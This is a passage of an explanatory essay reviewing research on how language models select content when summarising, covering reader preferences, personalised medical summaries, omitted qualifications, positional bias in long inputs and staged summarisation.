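The models' summaries also followed the order of the source more closely in every collection. Liu and colleagues measured this by matching each summary sentence to the most similar passage in the source and checking how far the sequence of passages followed the original order. This shows that models arrange content similarly, but not whether they choose the same content, since a writer can report the same three findings in any order. Models' tendency to neglect the middle of long inputs would more directly affect which content they choose.

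The prompt made some difference. On a smaller set of 120 samples, human summaries won 75% of comparisons for informativeness when the models had a one-sentence prompt, 71% when they had a detailed prompt, and 66% when they first listed the three to five most important claims. The lower figure for listing claims first is consistent with the PROFILE result, where the models also judged importance before writing, but the differences are small enough to be partly due to chance.

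As with completeness and pyramid scores, a higher score for informativeness doesn't mean a summary suits a particular reader. A skilled writer could include more detail than a model about findings A, B and C and still leave out the loan breach. Liu and colleagues' judges scored general qualities and didn't have to make a decision using the summaries.

Selecting the judges also removed many differences between them, as it had with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers. To qualify, candidates had to give a set of summaries scores similar to a subject expert's, and only 167 of the 787 who tried passed. Someone with unusual but genuine interests might well have failed.

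Some of the human advantage may come from knowing the audience. The human summaries of scientific papers were news articles for the general public, so their writers had a fairly clear idea of who would read them. But a better idea of the audience can't explain the whole gap, because the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five collections when crowd workers wrote new summaries from the same prompts the models had received.

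### What later models choose

A more recent experiment found that models choose much as people do. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, used 120 web pages where at least 12 people had marked passages for their own use. They counted the most-marked sentences, up to 15% of each page, as the crowd's choice. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 ranked all the sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

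Readers tend to mark early and long sentences, so a program could score well just by choosing those. The researchers therefore compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar length and position on the same page. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the popular sentences and 19.9% of the comparable ones. The difference averaged 0.196 across pages, compared with 0.088 for a simple word-counting method from 1958.

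They also tested how well one reader's marks predicted the choices of the rest. On the 92 pages where this was possible, a single reader scored 0.182, GPT-5.4 0.184 and Claude Opus 5 0.230. GPT-5.4 therefore predicted what readers would mark about as well as one reader did, although the uncertainty left room for a modest difference either way.

This seems to contradict Trienes and colleagues. Nakayashiki and Watanabe say the conflict is unresolved and suggest three possible reasons: the experiments measured people's views differently, one used summaries and the other a direct ranking, and only their own experiment controlled for position and length. The second seems especially plausible. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were also close to the experts', and GPT-4o's judgments in PROFILE were close to people's. In all three experiments, models did fairly well when asked to judge importance or quality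 directly, and the weak results came from the summaries they wrote.

Both authors work for Glasp, whose business is highlighting, but they report many claims that they withdrew, and the result holds under several checks. The result doesn't show that the models would suit an individual reader. A single reader predicted the crowd only modestly well, so much of what individuals marked wasn't the crowd's choice, and a model that matched the crowd perfectly could still miss it.

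The models did make similar choices. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared roughly 60% of the sentences they kept, compared with about 20% for random choices. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also describe *What Matters to an LLM?* (2026), a follow-up to the work by Trienes and colleagues. It found that language models converge on patterns of importance quite unlike those of older programs. It didn't compare the models with people's highlights, so we still don't know whether newer models' summaries come closer to what readers want.

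### Changing the reader

None of these experiments directly tested whether the ranking stays the same when the reader changes. Nakayashiki and Watanabe came closest by changing the instruction. When they asked GPT-5.4 which sentences a typical reader would highlight, instead of which were important to keep, the advantage for popular sentences fell from 0.158 to 0.074. The instruction affected what the model chose, but mentioning a reader made its choices less like those of actual readers. "A typical reader" is a vague description, and a more specific one might have helped.

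A direct test would be to have a model summarise the same report several times for the finance officer and several times for the engineer, telling it only the reader's job title. If two summaries for different readers shared as many claims as two summaries for the same reader, the ranking would be fixed, as the view requires. If the loan breach appeared in most of the finance officer's summaries and few of the engineer's, the ranking would be only a default.

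Tests by Tsaknakis and colleagues suggest that explicit instructions, at least, can override the ranking. A job title gives a model less information, because the model has to infer that a finance officer would want to know about the loan.

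## The view that the reader's preference is the wrong target

All three explanations so far assume that the finance officer wants particular findings and that a good summary would include them. But she hasn't read the report, so she may have no opinion about most of it. And if she does want particular findings, they may not be the ones she needs.

### Wanting something you haven't heard of

When the finance officer asks for the top three insights, she doesn't know about the loan breach, so she doesn't yet want to hear about it. But she has an interest in keeping the company solvent, and if someone told her about the breach, she would almost certainly want it in the summary. Saying she has a latent preference for including it is therefore a prediction about how she would react.

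That prediction is much less reliable for the timeline and staffing. In the six-finding example, the finance officer scores both at 5, but a real one might have no view about either until someone asked. She might then pick staffing because she had just come from a meeting about recruitment. If a model had given her the timeline instead, it wouldn't have missed anything she wanted.

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the comparisons that developers use to train models. They say this training assumes that each person has a preference about the output, that the task measures it properly, and that combining people's answers recovers the truth when they disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two assumptions, and Siththaranjan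 and colleagues' work on pooling challenges the third.

Proponents of this view cite older studies. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers correlated only weakly on several issues, as if many had answered at random. Jon Krosnick later suggested that people with no opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another but set a higher price on the one they had turned down. People also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent.

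Something similar could happen with summaries. If the finance officer compared two summaries side by side, she might choose the bland one because it reads more easily. If she rated each separately, she might score the one that mentions the loan breach higher. Two developers, one using her comparisons and the other her scores, would then train their models towards different summaries, and both could claim to be following her preferences.

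### From no preference to a settled one

Ghafouri and colleagues describe a range, from answers with no preference behind them to answers that express a settled view. To illustrate it, they used PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which one person gave identical replies scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| What they think lay behind the scores | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
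|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| A mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

The table includes only ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues had already picked out as inconsistent, so the 25 cases, 57% of the table, don't show that 57% of all ratings have no preference behind them. The researchers sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They thought nobody could about a greeting, so they put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk in the first row. But an annotator might have had a reason they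 couldn't see, such as a better reply from another model shortly before.

The inconsistency was less dramatic in their larger samples, where most judgments were fairly stable but a substantial minority were not. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated in PRISM, 20% had scores that differed by 15 points or more. They also compared 281 pairs of scores from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. The requests in each pair meant the same thing in different words. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

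The inconsistent ratings didn't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

None of these judgments were about summaries. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better, and a summary that mentions the breach is clearly better for the finance officer. A hired labeller with no stake in the loan might find the two summaries about equally good but still has to choose one. If so, the labellers who supply the training data are closer to having no preference than the people who will read the summaries.

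Defenders of the usual approach can reply that a reader who wavers but picks one summary 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, and that a model could reasonably learn from this. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference. But they say that a model that treats wavering as noise can't distinguish a person who is torn between two good options from one who has no view at all. The difference matters because a summariser should perhaps ask the torn reader a question that would only annoy the indifferent one.

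Consistency doesn't guarantee a good measurement. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning every time. "Insight" is ambiguous in the same way. A judge who always picks the most surprising finding would be consistent, but her choices would be a poor guide for a reader who wants findings she can act on.

### Recognising a preference in a draft

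One reply is that people who can't say what they want often recognize it when they see it. Tsaknakis and colleagues' simulated users did better when they could comment on drafts, but the researchers had given those users their preferences in advance, while real people may have to work theirs out.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could answer a question right away or first ask for help, either examples or a technical explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

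The three kinds of feature have counterparts in the six-finding report. The finance officer can say at once that she works in finance. She may not realise that she wants less about growth until she sees a draft. She may not care about the failed pump test until someone explains that it will delay the product whose sales were supposed to repay the loan. A one-line list of omitted topics would probably alert her to the loan breach, but "failed pump test" might mean nothing to her.

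The 85% and 75% are less impressive than they look, because Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference. Converse's respondents also gave answers, so an answer alone doesn't show that someone has a preference. The examples might have helped people discover what they already liked, given them something to like, or made them feel they ought to say something by now. Asking some people the same question twice without any help would have shown how much of the effect came from being asked again.

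Saracay and colleagues describe preferences as constructed, but their formal model treats them as something to discover. Each simulated user has a target item from the start, and the conversation only makes the user aware of more of that item's features. In tests based on this model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3% accuracy when it received all of the user's preferences at the start. Accuracy fell to 27.6% when it had to learn them over five turns of conversation and the user then had to pick the right item from its recommendations. This shows how much accuracy an agent can lose when users can't yet say what they want, provided that there is a right item to find.

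*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) provides evidence from 16 people revising real drafts with a system that generates several versions of a text, finds the main ways they differ in style, and turns these into sliders. The participants valued the options, but 15 of them disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes. However, unlike a writer who can see that a draft's tone is too formal, the finance officer can't tell from reading a draft that a loan breach is missing.

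People may be happy with a summary only because they don't know what it left out. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) warns that users of systems that help people describe their interests may not notice an omission until an example or a question prompts them, so their satisfaction can't show that the system has covered what interests them.

Researchers could test whether a draft reveals a reader's preference or creates it. Suppose half of a group of finance officers first saw a draft summary of findings A, B and C, and the other half first saw one of D, E and F. All would then read the full report and rank the six findings. If both halves ranked the loan breach first, its importance to them didn't depend on the draft. If each half favoured the findings it had seen first, the draft had shaped the preference, and a model that matched that preference would partly be matching its own earlier choice of what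 to include.

I would expect the finance officer to rank the breach near the top in both halves, while the timeline and staffing change position. The argument from constructed preferences is therefore strongest for the minor findings, where a wrong guess does the reader little harm, and it doesn't justify omitting the breach.

### What readers like and what they understand

Even a stable preference can be a poor guide to what a reader needs. For example, a reader can enjoy a summary of health information and still come away with a wrong idea about a treatment.

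In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training each read six summaries of review abstracts from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The first three were Cochrane's own plain-language summaries, written by the reviews' authors or editors. For each of the other three, the participant first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary that took those questions into account.

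Participants scored an average of 9.83 out of 12 on questions about the reviews when they had the personalised summaries, and 9.03 when they had the expert-written ones. The difference of 0.80 has a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.39. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with the personalised summaries, 13 did worse and 10 did the same.

Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities that Chan and colleagues asked about, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The quality closest to content selection was how well a summary focused on what the participant considered most relevant, and its rating rose from 3.97 to 4.35.

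On these averages, liking and understanding went together. But people who gave higher ratings didn't tend to understand more, since the correlations between ratings and test scores were all within 0.08 of zero. This is a useful but inconclusive warning against treating satisfaction as evidence of understanding. With 50 people, the experiment could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3. It also compared different people, some of whom may be generous with their ratings, so a given reader's favourite summary could still be better for her than the others.

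### A summary written for the test

The comprehension result has a serious problem because the model had the comprehension questions when it wrote the personalised summaries. The prompt, which Chan and colleagues print, required each summary to let a careful reader deduce every correct answer and to avoid adding statements that would support the wrong ones.

The questions were based partly on the expert-written summaries and had to be answerable from them, so those summaries should have contained the answers. But the experts didn't know which points a test would cover. GPT-5.2 had that information, so it could leave out other material and make the tested points clearer. Its summaries averaged 285 words, compared with 398 for the experts'. A student will probably do better on an exam with notes written by someone who has seen it than with the textbook, but we learn little from that about whether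 the notes suited the student.

The two formats differed in other ways too. Experts wrote one set of summaries, and a model wrote the personalised set. Participants also had a conversation about the abstract before reading a personalised summary, which could have taught them something whatever the summary said. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, because Chan and colleagues thought practice with a chatbot might help people with any summaries they read afterwards. Scores didn't climb steadily within either format, so practice is probably not the whole explanation, but it can't be ruled out because the order was fixed.

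We therefore can't credit the gain of 0.80 to personalisation. To isolate its effect, we would need GPT-5.2 to write summaries for some readers from their own questions and for others from a stranger's questions, without seeing the test in either case.

Chan and colleagues read the conversations of the five participants who lost more than one point. One had asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant, and then missed several questions on treatment outcomes and adverse events. Another had read the chatbot's description of what childcare health programmes often include, and then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusion that such programmes had little or no effect on diet or physical activity.

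In the first case, the reader got what she asked for and still missed the findings. Her summary was supposed to contain them, so her questions may have distracted her from the main results. But Chan and colleagues looked for explanations after seeing the scores, and these five had scored unusually well with the expert-written summaries (about 11 out of 12), so their scores were likely to drop somewhat anyway.

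### The price of personalising

Chan and colleagues also tested whether personalising makes summaries less reliable. They used five models to generate summaries separate from the ones participants had read, based on participants' answers to a survey about their background and health interests. The table shows results for the strongest and smallest models.

| Model | Information about the reader | Reader's questions answered | Claims supported by the abstract | Added background supported | Summaries reinforcing bias |
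|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Survey answers | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | First-person story | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Survey answers | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | First-person story | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 6.5% |

The first three columns of scores run from 0 to 1, with half marks for partial answers or partial support. GPT-5.2 wrote the story by rewriting the survey answers as if the participant were describing themselves.

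Personalising GPT-5.2's summaries made them considerably more relevant and slightly less faithful. Personalisation also made summaries from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, less faithful, but they answered hardly any more of the readers' questions.

The large drop in the background column is harder to interpret. An automatic judge checked each added explanation against five excerpts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. A true statement fails this check if none of the excerpts mentions it, so some of what looks like fabrication may be ordinary background knowledge. The judge seems fairly reliable for these claims, as its verdicts matched the majority of three medical annotators on 91% of a sample of 77.

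We should be much less confident in the bias figures. GPT-5.2 judged whether each summary introduced or endorsed a prejudiced view of a group, and it agreed with the majority of the medical annotators on only 60% of the summaries they checked. It also judged its own summaries and found none of them biased. The flagged cases were concentrated in Qwen3-4B's story-based summaries, which is a reason to check small models that receive such stories, but counts of zero don't prove that a model is safe.

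### Qualifications nobody asks for

Readers also need some information they would rarely ask for. Suppose the report says that revenue grew by 12%, and two pages later adds that most of the increase came from one order that won't be repeated. A summary that gives the 12% figure without the later remark is still accurate and faithful to the report, but the finance officer may conclude from it that further growth can fix the loan breach.

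The missing remark is an omitted qualification, a limit that the reader didn't ask for but without which she will draw a wrong conclusion. We can recognise one by asking whether learning of it would make her take back something she had concluded from the summary. She would take back her forecast if she learned about the single order, but learning which month it arrived wouldn't change any of her conclusions.

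Peters and Chin-Yee studied the closely related problem of overgeneralised claims. Besides the abstracts, they had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles, and they compared the results with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

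If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 76%, which is nearly twice as many, not nearly five times. That gap is still large. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so a writer can shorten an article without broadening its conclusions.

In one case, the source reported that the drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control "through 26 weeks" in young people with type 2 diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood sugar control in this group. A physician who read only the summary would not learn how long the trial had tested the drug, or that the drug hadn't changed patients' body mass index.

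Not every case is this misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted changes from past to present tense, such as writing that coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat when the source said it "did not". They measured departures from the source and didn't judge whether the broader claim was justified. They ran their latest tests in March 2025, so current models may do better.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by 90% across the models. The instruction backfired with ChatGPT-4o, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer generalised conclusions (24 in 100 summaries instead of 31). Turning the randomness of the output down to its minimum worked better, with odds 76% lower than at a common higher setting.

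Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate outputs during training prefer confident, widely applicable statements to hedged ones. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a model that matched those preferences more closely would omit more qualifications. A reader who likes the clean sentence about 12% growth would be worse off for getting it.

Readers may also differ over how much a sentence claims. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unqualified statements such as "the treatment is effective" differently. A summary that gives a scientist the right impression could mislead a patient, even if both wanted the same findings.

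### Four possible targets

If a reader's preference can be unformed or unhelpful, a summariser might aim at something else. Suppose the finance officer has to ask the bank to overlook the breach, and the bank will want to know when the company can meet the loan condition again. That depends on the timeline and on fixing the pump, which she doesn't know about yet. The table shows the summary she would get under each of four targets and its value according to her original scores.

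| Target | Findings in the summary | Value on her scores |
|---|---|---|
| Her stated wish ("top three insights") | Any three, such as A, B and C | 16 |
| Her wish after reading the whole report | D, A and either B or C | 21 |
| Success at her task | D, B and E | 16 |
| A fixed minimum (E), then her own choice | E, D and A | 17 |

**The reader's stated wish** is easy to find out, and a model should normally respect it. She knows things the model doesn't. If she says she has already heard about the pump, for example, repeating it wastes her time. But a request for the "top three insights" allows almost any selection, so her stated wish can't explain what was wrong with the bland summary.

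The bland summary didn't give the finance officer what she would want from it after reading the whole report, but that preference is awkward to measure. Someone who has read the report no longer needs the summary, and reading may have changed what she cares about. Developers could ask a few finance officers to read reports in full and use their choices to predict what other officers like them would want, as long as those choices were reasonably stable.

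If the target is **success at her task**, the pump test matters. On her original scores, the summary that prepares her for the bank is worth 16 points, the same as the bland one. Those scores reflect how little she understood about the pump. If the full report made the connection clear to her, her score for E would rise, and what she wanted would move closer to what she needed. The two can still differ when a reader understands perfectly well, as with a patient who would rather not see a survival rate.

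Spärck Jones's test is of this kind, since it checks whether librarians make the same decisions from summaries as from full reviews. It works when the reader has a definite decision to make. Someone reading out of curiosity has no task, and a model that invents one for her may lecture her instead of summarizing.

A fixed minimum protects readers who don't know what to ask for, but it takes up space. If every three-finding summary of the report had to include the pump test, the best summaries for the finance officer, the engineer and the lawyer would be worth 17, 22 and 19 points, an average of 19.3 instead of 21.7. If every summary had to include both the pump test and the loan breach, the average would be 16.7, the same as for the bland summary, and the whole benefit of knowing the reader would be lost.

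The prompt that spoils Chan and colleagues' comprehension test is a fair example of a fixed minimum. The summary had to cover the points that medical annotators had chosen, whatever the participant asked about, but the rest could be adapted. But the annotators found it hard to agree on those points. For each review they chose four of ten candidate questions, and on a trial set of ten reviews, the questions they chose in common made up 41% of all those chosen. Two people choosing at random would average about 27%.

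If even trained annotators agree only moderately about what every reader must know, a long list of compulsory findings would largely reflect the tastes of whoever wrote it. A better minimum would cover serious dangers and the qualifications needed to keep the chosen findings from misleading. Many of these qualifications take only a few words. In "Revenue grew by 12%, mostly from one order", the qualification adds four words to the finance officer's summary, which leaves room to mention the loan breach.

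## Whether long sources make the failure worse

The invented report has six findings, but a real report of 200 pages could have hundreds. A longer source could make a model more likely to miss what the reader wanted. More findings have to fit into the same three places in the summary. The model may also use some parts of a long source less than others. And a system that summarises the source in stages may drop a finding before it takes the reader into account.

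### More findings to choose from

There are 120 ways to choose three findings from 10, and 20,708,500 ways to choose three from 500. The number of ways to choose three from n is

n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) / 6

A short request therefore leaves more of the choice open when the source is long. Suppose the finance officer says something about her job that rules out half the findings. That leaves 10 possible summaries if the source has 10 findings, and 2,573,000 if it has 500. Before she rules anything out, seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of the 120 possible summaries of the shorter source, but it takes 25 to identify one of the 20,708,500 for the longer one.

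This count exaggerates the difficulty, because most of those sets aren't worth considering. If 480 of the 500 findings are trivial, such as the date of a routine meeting, there are only 1,140 ways to choose three from the rest. If those 20 findings repeat just eight distinct points, there are only 56 ways, fewer than the 120 for a short report with 10 distinct findings.

A more useful question is how much the reader loses. If we added 494 worthless findings to the six-finding report, the bland summary (growth, timeline and staffing) would still give the finance officer 5 points less than her own choice. But suppose the longer report has three findings like the loan breach, each worth 10 to her, 1 to the engineer and 3 to the lawyer, as well as three like the failed pump test and three like the contract clause. Growth, timeline and staffing still have the highest average values, so a model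 given no information about the reader would still choose them, and she would still get 16 points. Her own choice would now be worth 30, so she would lose 14 points instead of 5.

So in this example, extra length does harm only if it adds more findings that matter a lot to one reader and little to the others. Company reports probably grow this way, since each department adds its own chapter. The finance officer is also less likely to notice what the summary left out, because checking 200 pages takes so long.

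### Where a finding sits in the source

Researchers have found that language models often make better use of the beginning and end of a long input than of the middle, a pattern they call "lost in the middle". So we can't always assume, as we have so far, that the model takes every finding into account.

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) studied this in summaries by creating collections of documents in which they knew where every insight appeared. Each collection had a topic, such as three students discussing how to prepare for an exam. A language model divided the topic into about nine subtopics and wrote several specific insights for each. One was that a student does ten minutes of deep breathing before bed. The model then wrote about 100 documents of roughly 750 words, each containing a chosen set of insights. Every insight appeared in at least five documents.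 The collections averaged 93,000 tokens.

The model under test received the whole collection and a query about one subtopic, such as what the students say about managing stress. It had to write one bullet point for each relevant insight and cite the documents that contained it. The prompt specified how many bullet points to write.

Laban and colleagues scored the answers in three ways:

- **Coverage:** each expected insight earns 100 if the summary fully includes it, 50 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The summary's score is the average.
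- **Citation:** for each insight covered, the score combines the share of cited documents that really contain it with the share of documents containing it that the summary cites.
- **Joint score:** this multiplies the coverage and citation scores for each insight and averages the results over all the expected insights.

In one example, the summary fully covered an insight about taking study breaks, partly covered one about a meditation app and missed one about deep breathing, so its coverage score was 50. Its citation scores for the two insights it covered were 29 and 73, so its joint score was only 21.8.

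To test the effect of position, the researchers moved all the documents relevant to a query to the start or end of the collection. The table gives the joint scores.

| Model | Relevant documents first | Relevant documents last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did better with the relevant documents at the end, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with them at the start. Every model did better with either of these orders than with a random one, perhaps because sorting also put the relevant documents next to each other. The scores combine coverage and citation, so a lower score could mean that a model left out more insights or only that it cited them less well.

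In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2025), Wan, Vig and colleagues asked whether models are also less accurate about the middle of a source. They matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it, then checked how strong that support was. On four of their six collections, sentences about the middle documents tended to be less faithful than those about the first and last.

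Their results were less consistent when they reordered the documents for GPT-4o. On one collection of related scientific papers, 62.1% of the content was faithful when the most important paper was in the middle, compared with 67.6% when it came first and 68.2% when it came last. But when they reordered the sections of single scientific articles, putting the most important section in the middle gave the best results by a small margin. Because these scores measure errors, they don't show whether the models left out more from the middle.

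Position can also be a reasonable guide to importance, since many writers put their main points first. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite an older experiment in which a summariser that used only the position of each sentence scored 40.08 for words shared with human-written summaries, while the full version, which also used the sentences' content, scored 41.31. Favouring the opening may work for most readers, but it fails the finance officer if the loan breach is in a note on page 140.

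### How large the effect is in newer models

The evidence on 2026 models is patchy. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven other models two or four video clips and asked for a summary of each clip. They rotated the clips so each appeared in every position. With four clips, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the middle two about as well as the outer two; the difference was never much more than two percentage points, and sometimes it favoured the middle.

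Some differences were much larger with two clips, but they went in opposite directions. With short clips of household activities, GPT-5.4 covered the first clip better and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second. Each setting had only 27 groups of clips, so some of this may be chance. GPT-5.4's weaker summaries tended to be generic rather than empty, for instance mentioning workers near a plaster machine without saying they were making plaster.

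*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested open models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, on sets of news articles. Changing the order of the articles typically changed the shared-word score by less than 2 points out of 100. This suggests that order matters little overall, but a summary could leave out the loan breach with little change in its score.

These tests used clips of at most two minutes and sets of news articles, so they are weak evidence about a 200-page report. For much longer inputs, the best evidence comes from tests of how well models find information. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens. GPT-5.2's retrieval score averaged 88 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but only 47 over lengths up to a million. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 85 to 50. But models differed a lot. Across all the tasks, Claude Opus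 4.6 lost only 8.5% of its score over the longer range, while the worst model lost 60.5%.

A 200-page report with 400 words per page has about 107,000 tokens, if 750 words make 1,000 tokens. That is within the range where these models did fairly well. The steep losses matter more to someone summarising an archive or a year of correspondence. The benchmark doesn't include open-ended summarising because its designers had no sufficiently reliable way to score it.

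Liu and colleagues compared human and model summaries and, for scientific papers, broke the results down by length. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored higher on informativeness by 0.18 for the shortest third of the papers, 0.29 for the middle third and 0.54 for the longest. Their lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. This is consistent with length making models' summaries worse, but the longer papers may also have been harder in other ways. Language models also seem to have done the scoring, and they may have been less accurate on the longer papers too.

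Position seems to have a small and inconsistent effect in current models when the input is short. We don't yet know how large the effect is when they summarise a long text.

### Summaries of summaries

Some systems never give a model the whole source at once. In hierarchical merging, a model summarises each section separately, then merges the summaries until only one is left. This lets a system handle a source of any length, but it can lose what the reader cares about before the model is told anything about the reader.

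Suppose a system divides the report into 20 sections and keeps three findings from each, without using the finance officer's request. If the loan breach ranks fourth in its section, the system drops it, and the final stage can't include it even with a perfect description of her job. Because models tend to drop the same kinds of information first, this could happen every time. Each added stage is another chance to lose a finding. If each stage independently keeps a finding 80% of the time, the finding survives three stages 51% of the time.

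Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*. They shortened 300 paragraphs to about a quarter of their length when they knew only one question about each, then used the shortened paragraphs to answer that question and others that came later. For one paragraph, the known question was whether Pushkin was a published and recognised author. Selecting sentences for this question kept the two that answered it and dropped the one about his transfer from the capital in 1820, which a later question was about.

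Selecting sentences for the known question, rather than deleting them at random, raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points but didn't detectably help with later questions on average. It raised accuracy by 4.3 points on later questions that relied on some of the same sentences and lowered it by 2.9 points on those that relied on different sentences.

They also had two models, Qwen3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, write summaries of the same length. When the models wrote general summaries without knowing the questions, accuracy on later questions was about 76% and 79%, compared with 89% with the full text. When they wrote for the known question instead, accuracy on later questions fell by about another 10 points. Summarising for the wrong purpose at an early stage can therefore do more harm than summarising for no particular purpose. However, the paragraphs had at most 20 sentences, so the figures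 may not apply to long reports.

A program that deleted the less informative words, without seeing any question, did slightly better on later questions than either model's general summaries. Its text was choppy but kept more of the facts. On records of a shopping assistant's work, where later steps needed exact order or product numbers, the program didn't detectably beat random deletion. The best way to shorten a source for unknown purposes therefore depends on what people will need from it.

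A word limit can also remove a finding that no model has judged unimportant. In one case from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), GPT-6 Luna kept a running summary of facts about a user, including loyalty to a skincare brand. After eight sessions, the brand appeared at word 136 of 340. After 30 sessions, it appeared at word 1,164 of 1,255. The next few versions exceeded the word limit, so the system cut text from the end, and the brand was gone by session 35.

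Wan and colleagues found that two staged methods produced less faithful summaries than giving GPT-4o all the documents at once. The methods were hierarchical merging and incremental updating, in which the model revises one summary as it reads each new document. With incremental updating, the model tended either to keep what it had written about the first document or to concentrate on the last. On three collections, the summaries seem to have contained nothing from some of the documents in between.

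Summarizing a long source in stages can also help. In *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026), an ordinary model's summaries became less relevant as meeting transcripts got longer, but summaries from a method that worked through the transcripts in segments did not. However, the segment-based summaries averaged 4.66% of the transcript's length, while the ordinary model's were below 1% for transcripts over 10,000 tokens. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the summaries being longer.

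Keeping the original text available can limit the loss. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) sends source passages to the next stage along with the summaries, or instead of them. But the system uses the summaries to help choose these passages, so a finding that the first summary left out might still be lost.

Keeping the original helps only if the model goes back to it. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a legal assistant that completed fewer tasks correctly as the number of source documents grew. Giving it a stored summary of each document made almost no difference on average. Results were worst on tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, when the assistant read the summary instead of the document. A finance officer's assistant might do better to use section summaries to find the section on borrowing, then read the section itself.

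### Selecting from a list of points

Another method is to keep almost everything in the first stage and select from it in a separate step. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model break each source into key points, each a single piece of information. A mathematical rule then selected some of the points, and the model rewrote them as a summary.

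The rule, called a determinantal point process, gives each possible set of points a probability. Sets whose points differ from one another are more likely than sets that repeat themselves. If the system knows what the user wants, it also favours relevant points. For a set of two points, the probability is proportional to

r₁² × r₂² × (1 − s²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the points' relevance and s is their similarity, which is 1 for identical points. Larger sets use a determinant, which extends the same idea to all the similarities within the set.

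Suppose the loan breach has a relevance of 0.9 for the finance officer. The report repeats it in the notes to the accounts, and the repetition also has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity to the first mention of 0.9. The timeline has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity to the breach of 0.1. The breach and its repetition score 0.9² × 0.9² × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.12. The breach and the timeline score about 0.29, so the rule is more than twice as likely to choose that pair, even though the timeline is less relevant than the repetition.

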